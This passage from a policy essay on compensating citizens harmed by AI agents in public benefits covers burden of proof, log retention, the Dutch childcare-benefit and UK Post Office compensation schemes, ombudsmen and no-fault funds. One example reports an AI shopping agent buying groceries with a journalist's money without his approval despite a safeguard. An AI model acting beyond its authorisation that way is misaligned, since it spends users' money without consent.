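A simple reform would put the burden of proof on the state. Once a claimant showed that an agent had handled her case and gave a plausible account of an error, the agency would have to prove what happened or lose on that point. Similar rules already exist. Banks have to show that a customer authorised a payment, authorities have to rebut a presumption of discrimination, and the EU's new product liability rules let courts presume a defect in some cases.

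British benefits law also supports this approach. In *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), the department had refused a man help with his brother's funeral because he could not give details about his estranged siblings. The House of Lords ruled for him. Lady Hale described a benefit claim as a joint investigation, in which the department must look for information that it can find and the claimant cannot. An agent's log is information of this kind.

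Keeping records probably costs little. If a conversation and its tool calls take up 100 kilobytes of text, three million conversations need 300 gigabytes, which costs a few dollars a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Storing documents costs more, and so does paying staff to find files, remove other people's data and answer requests. That expense would grow if every claimant could demand a full technical inquiry. An agency could keep it down by automatically sending each claimant the six records with any adverse decision, since many disputes would end when both sides saw the same misread figure. Full logs also contain details of citizens' private affairs, so the agency would have to limit access and delete the logs after the period for claims.

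Secrecy is seldom a strong objection to disclosure. The parent needs to know what happened to her payslip, and explaining that seldom requires revealing the model's internal workings or the contractor's code. When it does, a judge can examine them privately, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows. A supplier that refuses even private review can sell its software for less serious uses, which is roughly the outcome Houston reached.

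Gaming is a more serious worry, because fraudsters who learn exactly why an agency chose someone for a check can stay below the threshold. This is a good reason to be careful about disclosing selection rules, but it hardly applies to explaining a misread income or a duplicate payment. Claimants could also falsely say that the agent gave them wrong advice, knowing that the state must disprove it. A ministry with proper logs can answer such a claim in minutes. Without logs, it would sometimes pay a false claim, but it chose not to keep the evidence, and honest claimants had no way to keep it themselves.

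Agencies may respond by keeping logs and then overwhelming people with them, so their burden should include giving an explanation that the claimant can use, as in Dun & Bradstreet. The parent should still have to prove her losses, because she knows why she moved out of her flat and has the rent arrears letters to show it. But if she claims that the agent told her not to report her pay rise and the ministry cannot produce the conversation, the court should believe her unless something else makes her account unlikely.

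## Compensating thousands of people at once

The agent treated the parent's pay for the year so far as her pay for one month. It has probably done the same with other payslips in that layout, because software tends to repeat a mistake under the same conditions. If 100,000 families sent in such payslips and the agent misread 3 per cent of them, it would wrongly stop the benefits of 3,000 families.

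### Why separate claims leave most people out

Any of those families could appeal, and most would win with the payslip as evidence. But each appeal corrects only one family's case, so if one family in twenty appeals and wins, 150 get their benefit back and 2,850 do not. The agency can also concede the appeals one at a time, so that no tribunal ever rules on the method.

Suing for damages works even less well, because few lawyers will take a claim worth 3,060 euros. A group action spreads the cost, but a court first has to agree that the claims are similar enough, which the judge in *Cahoo* did not. Even a successful group action may bring claimants little. In December 2019, the Post Office settled with about 550 sub-postmasters for £57.75 million. Lawyers and the firm that had funded the case took about £46 million, leaving a little over £20,000 each for people who had lost businesses and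 homes.

After the worst failures, governments have therefore set up their own compensation schemes. The two largest for harm caused by faulty official systems are in the Netherlands and Britain.

### The Dutch recovery operation

The Dutch scheme compensates parents whom the tax administration wronged in the childcare benefits affair. In March 2020 the cabinet set aside about 500 million euros for the scheme. That December it promised 30,000 euros to every wronged parent, regardless of the size of their loss, so that families would not have to wait for a full calculation.

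Parents had to apply, normally by the end of 2023. *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026), a progress report signed by the responsible state secretary, lists 69,577 applications by the end of 2025. The state had recognised 43,753 of the applicants as victims.

An application starts with a quick check. A caseworker then goes through each benefit year, hears the parent's account and calculates what the state owes her. She receives the benefit she wrongly lost, another 25 per cent of that amount for financial damage, and 500 euros for distress for every half-year between the first bad news and the decision. If the total is below 30,000 euros, she gets 30,000.

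Suppose a parent wrongly lost 10,000 euros and waited ten years for a decision. She would be due the 10,000 euros she lost, a quarter of that amount (2,500 euros), and 10,000 euros for distress. This comes to 22,500 euros before interest, so she would receive the minimum instead. If she had lost 40,000 euros, she would receive 60,000. The payment for distress grows until the state decides, so delay increases what the state owes.

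About 60 per cent of recognised parents received exactly 30,000 euros, and the average payment was about 40,400 euros. The first check was unreliable. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, failed it but were later recognised after the full assessment.

The operation had cost about 6.9 billion euros by the end of 2025, of which a little over 1.7 billion went to the 30,000-euro payments and assessed compensation. The state also cancelled about 1.06 billion euros that families owed to public bodies, paid some of their private debts, gave more than 115,000 children up to 10,000 euros each, and employed the equivalent of almost 1,900 full-time staff. The expected total is now 11.6 billion euros, about 23 times the first budget. That is about 265,000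 euros per recognised parent, although part of it goes to children, former partners, creditors and officials.

The state finished nearly all the assessments by the end of 2025, but 8,703 objections were still open. Parents can also claim for losses that the formula does not cover, such as a lost job or home. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had done so, and the government expected a total of about 26,000, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, reported in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) that spending in 2025 was 1.2 billion euros under budget, mainly because these claims were late.

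At first a committee calculated each of these extra losses. It gave about 550 opinions in 2025, while some 9,000 parents waited, and the ministry estimated that finishing this way would take another ten to twenty years. The government now steers parents towards two quicker routes that use the same table of standard amounts. In one, a foundation called SGH listens to a parent's story and works out a sum from it. In the other, parents enter their own losses in an online service called MijnHerstel.

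SGH completes about 300 cases a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). In July it had about 7,250 open claims, or two years' work at 300 a month. In *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a member of parliament's questions to the government, Moinat (2026) cited a newspaper report that parents waited 180 days before SGH took up their claims.

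### The Post Office schemes

Britain has several schemes for Horizon victims, depending on what happened to each person. The Post Office opened one in May 2020 for people who had paid to cover false shortfalls but had neither joined the group action nor been convicted. It took until 2023 to make offers to the first 2,417 applicants. Since 2023, the business department has run a separate scheme for members of the group action, whose settlement had left them with little. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024, and that July the department opened a further scheme for the people whose convictions it had quashed.

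Each scheme now lets people with quashed convictions take a fixed £600,000 and most other claimants take £75,000. Either sum requires little evidence beyond proof that the claimant belongs in the scheme. Claimants who think they lost more can instead ask for an assessment, with accounts, medical reports and argument about what their business would have earned. The government introduced the fixed sums late, announcing the £600,000 in September 2023 and extending the £75,000 to the Post Office's own scheme in March 2024, when it also topped up people who had already settled for less.

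Payments then sped up, passing £1 billion in June 2025 and reaching about £1.2 billion, to more than 9,000 people, by October. Assessed claims stayed slow. Alan Bates, who led the group action, said in January 2024 that his first offer was about a sixth of what he had claimed. He settled in November 2025.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that the Post Office and its lawyers had been needlessly adversarial over larger claims, and that this had pushed settlements down. The government agreed to his recommendation that it pay for legal advice for people in the Post Office's scheme, who had often filled in the forms without a lawyer.

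Taxpayers have paid for all this so far. In January 2024 Fujitsu accepted that it had a moral obligation to contribute, but it wanted to wait for the inquiry's findings before agreeing a figure. By the end of 2025 it had paid nothing towards the schemes.

### What sped payment up and what slowed it down

Requiring people to apply takes time on both sides. The Dutch state had to examine about 25,800 applications that did not lead to recognition, and some victims surely never applied. A smaller Dutch scheme required no application. It covers people whom the tax office had wrongly labelled as deliberate or grossly careless and then refused a payment plan for other benefits. The state already knew who they were, so it contacted and paid about 4,800 of them. An agency with good logs could do the same after an agent's error, for example by searching for every case in which the agent entered a year's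 pay as a month's.

The amount of proof required matters even more. MijnHerstel assumes that the benefits affair caused certain typical losses and pays standard amounts for them. Since this summer, a parent can ask for an individual calculation of her actual loss, but she then has to show how large the loss was and that the affair plausibly caused it. A parent who uses MijnHerstel can expect an offer after about a month, while SGH takes three times as long, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

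Asking for little proof also means paying some people who were not wronged. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC claimed that at least 20,000 Dutch parents had received compensation they were not due. The dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they supposedly ignored letters. If the tax office could not show that it had sent the letters, that could count in the parent's favour. Mail records later turned out to be usable, but the caseworkers had not consulted them.

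Palmen called the article wrong and incomplete. She argued that the records show that a standard letter went out but not how the parent answered, and that many parents had several grounds for compensation. She also refused to reassess anyone, because the state had promised that recognised parents would never have to repay the money. That promise seems right, because sudden demands for repayment were the original harm. But it means nobody will find out how much the state overpaid, so NRC's figure remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

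Making a fixed sum final ends cases, but it can leave people with too little. A sub-postmaster who takes the £75,000 gives up any larger claim, so independent advice beforehand is very important. The Dutch minimum is not final, so parents got money early and could still claim more. However, those further claims created a second queue, which has now lasted longer than the first. Changing the rules midway made the second queue worse. In 2025 the Dutch committee dropped 273 cases it had already worked on because the parents moved to a different route.

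A compensation scheme also does not stop people from going to court. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by one affected parent's children, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling. The case concerns one family, but more than 115,000 children have received payments of up to 10,000 euros, and some may have lost much more.

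Who runs the scheme affects whether people trust it. Four in five Dutch parents choose SGH, which Princess Laurentien founded, over the finance ministry's faster online service. Their choice is understandable, since the ministry's tax office harmed them. In Britain, the Post Office decided claims against itself for years. But an outside body isn't always faster. The Dutch state had a private company handle some objections in 2025, which saved no time because of computer problems and poor handovers.

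### What an ombudsman can and cannot do

An ombudsman investigates complaints about public bodies free of charge, which suits people with small losses. An ombudsman can also consider conduct that is wrong but lawful. In Britain the parent could complain through her member of parliament about the agent's false answer on her pay rise, even though a court might award her nothing. The parliamentary ombudsman looks for maladministration, which includes careless advice and long delays, and can recommend an apology, a payment and a remedy for everyone else in the same position.

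But the ombudsman cannot make a department pay. In *Bradley* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject a finding of maladministration, but this requirement does not apply to recommendations for compensation. In March 2024 the ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to write to women whose state pension age was rising, and suggested payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each. The government accepted that its letters had gone out late and apologised, but refused to pay anyone. It reconsidered and refused again in January 2026.

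An early ombudsman investigation may also fail to bring prompt compensation. In August 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose childcare benefit the tax office had stopped, and said they deserved an apology and compensation. The 30,000-euro promise came more than three years later. In Australia the ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 but did not establish that it was unlawful, and the royal commission later found that the two departments had misled the investigation.

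If a British bank's customer accepts the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision, the bank has to pay. The parent could therefore get a binding ruling over a payment her bank had mishandled, but only a recommendation over the benefit the ministry had stopped. Giving the public-sector ombudsman the same power for small sums would be a modest reform. Ministers would object that an unelected official should not commit public money. That objection has some force when a finding covers millions of people, as with the pensions, but very little when the sum is 3,060 euros.

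### Paying first and dividing the cost later

Both schemes began years after the harm, when politicians could no longer resist them, so some people want rules in place beforehand. Haykel's report for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), describes three ways to deal with harm by AI agents. The "stick" is ordinary liability, which makes a responsible party pay. The "carrot" gives companies immunity in return for outside audits and openness about their systems. The "net" is a no-fault scheme that pays victims quickly, whoever was to blame.

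Haykel wants policymakers to work out how to combine them. One of the report's examples supports the net. In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without his approval, although OpenAI had built in a safeguard to prevent this. Haykel points out that agents may do harm even when nobody has been grossly careless, and in those cases a fault rule leaves the victim with nothing. The carrot is a poor fit for a state platform because American agencies already have immunity from many claims, and extending it to their suppliers would remove one of the few defendants a citizen can still sue.

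Outside AI, the United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries from a no-fault fund since 1988. A tax of 75 cents per dose, for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund. If a listed injury appears within a set time after the injection, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. Claimants generally have to go through this programme before they can sue a manufacturer. It has paid out more than $5 billion, but removing the question of fault speeds up claims only if cause is also easy to establish. Injuries outside the list need expert evidence, Congress limited the number of officials who decide cases to eight, and claims often take years.

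The law could often presume that a benefits agent caused any overdraft charge or rent arrears that arose while payments were wrongly stopped, unless the ministry proved otherwise. The presumption would apply once the decision was reversed, so nobody would have to study the model before a family received its money.

Strict state liability reaches a similar result without a separate fund. The ministry would have to compensate people for its agent's unlawful decisions whether or not an official was careless, and would then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Germany's short-lived 1981 Act contained such a rule for technical devices. Spain has a much broader rule, under which people have a year to claim from the authority itself for harm that public services cause, even when the services worked normally. The authority must then recover the money from any official who acted deliberately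 or with gross negligence.

Spanish courts have narrowed the rule in practice. Annulment of an official act does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation, and judges often refuse to award it if the authority had interpreted the law reasonably. That exception makes sense for difficult legal questions, but it would rarely help a ministry whose agent mistook a year's pay for a month's.

Paying first can weaken deterrence. If a fund always pays, the contractor has less reason to test its software, and the Horizon schemes show how hard it can be for the state to recover money from a supplier that has only a moral obligation to contribute. A contract could avoid this by fixing the supplier's share in advance, say at 30 per cent of every payment that results from an agent's error, regardless of fault. Britain's scam refunds already split the cost between two firms in this way. A firm with a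 reliable agent could then offer a lower price than a careless firm.

Liability may also do little to deter a ministry. By the end of 2025, Dutch courts had set the recovery organisation 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them. It had also paid more than 59 million euros in penalties for late decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Taxpayers funded the penalties, and officials could not supply the experienced lawyers the organisation had failed to hire. Losing the deterrent effect of lawsuits therefore matters less when the defendant is a ministry than when it is a company.

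A better objection is that the cost is open-ended, as the growth from 500 million to 11.6 billion euros shows. A legislature can cap the fund, but victims then bear the shortfall if too many people qualify. India's compensation for small frauds limits its cost by capping each person's payment, which is fairer because everyone knows in advance what they will get.

Insurance could spread contractors' costs over time, and a ministry could require them to buy it. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect an agent before covering it. But they depend on losses not all happening at once, and one faulty model update could harm customers of many firms on the same day. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude harm from generative AI. If a state requires cover, only the largest firms may be able to get it, or the policy may exclude the errors it was meant to cover.

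### Ten thousand families

In an invented example for comparing the options, the agent has wrongly stopped the benefits of 10,000 families, and the ministry has already repaid the arrears. Besides the arrears, 7,000 families each lost 200 euros in charges and interest, 2,500 each lost 3,060 euros, like the parent, and 500 each lost 12,000 euros. These additional losses total 15.05 million euros.

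Assume that assessing a claim costs 1,500 euros, making an automatic payment costs 20 euros, and each lawsuit costs the state 10,000 euros. Without a scheme, 100 of the worst-hit families sue and half win.

| Approach | Paid to families | Handling | Total cost to the state | Losses left with families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | €0.6m | €1m | €1.6m | €14.45m |
| Assess every family | €15.05m | €15m | €30.05m | None |
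| Pay everyone €1,000 at once, assess those who ask for more | €20.65m | €4.7m | €25.35m | None |
| Pay everyone €30,000 at once | €300m | €0.2m | €300.2m | None |

Lawsuits are by far the cheapest for the state because the families bear almost all of the loss. Among the schemes, paying 1,000 euros at once costs less than assessing everyone, even though it gives 7,000 families 800 euros more than they lost. The overpayment totals 5.6 million euros, but the ministry saves 10.3 million in handling. That saving disappears if the sum is too large. A payment of 30,000 euros suited Dutch families who had spent years in debt, but it would be far too much here.

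The result depends on the assumptions. If an assessment cost only 700 euros, assessing everyone would be slightly cheaper. A larger fixed payment would also attract more false claims if people had to apply, but a ministry would largely avoid this by finding the families in its own logs.

Under the third option, the parent receives 1,000 euros without filling in a form. She then sends the ministry her bank statements and the bill for the move, and it pays her the remaining 2,060. If the 1,000 euros had been a final settlement, she would have had to choose between taking it at once and waiting for the full amount, perhaps with the rent already overdue.
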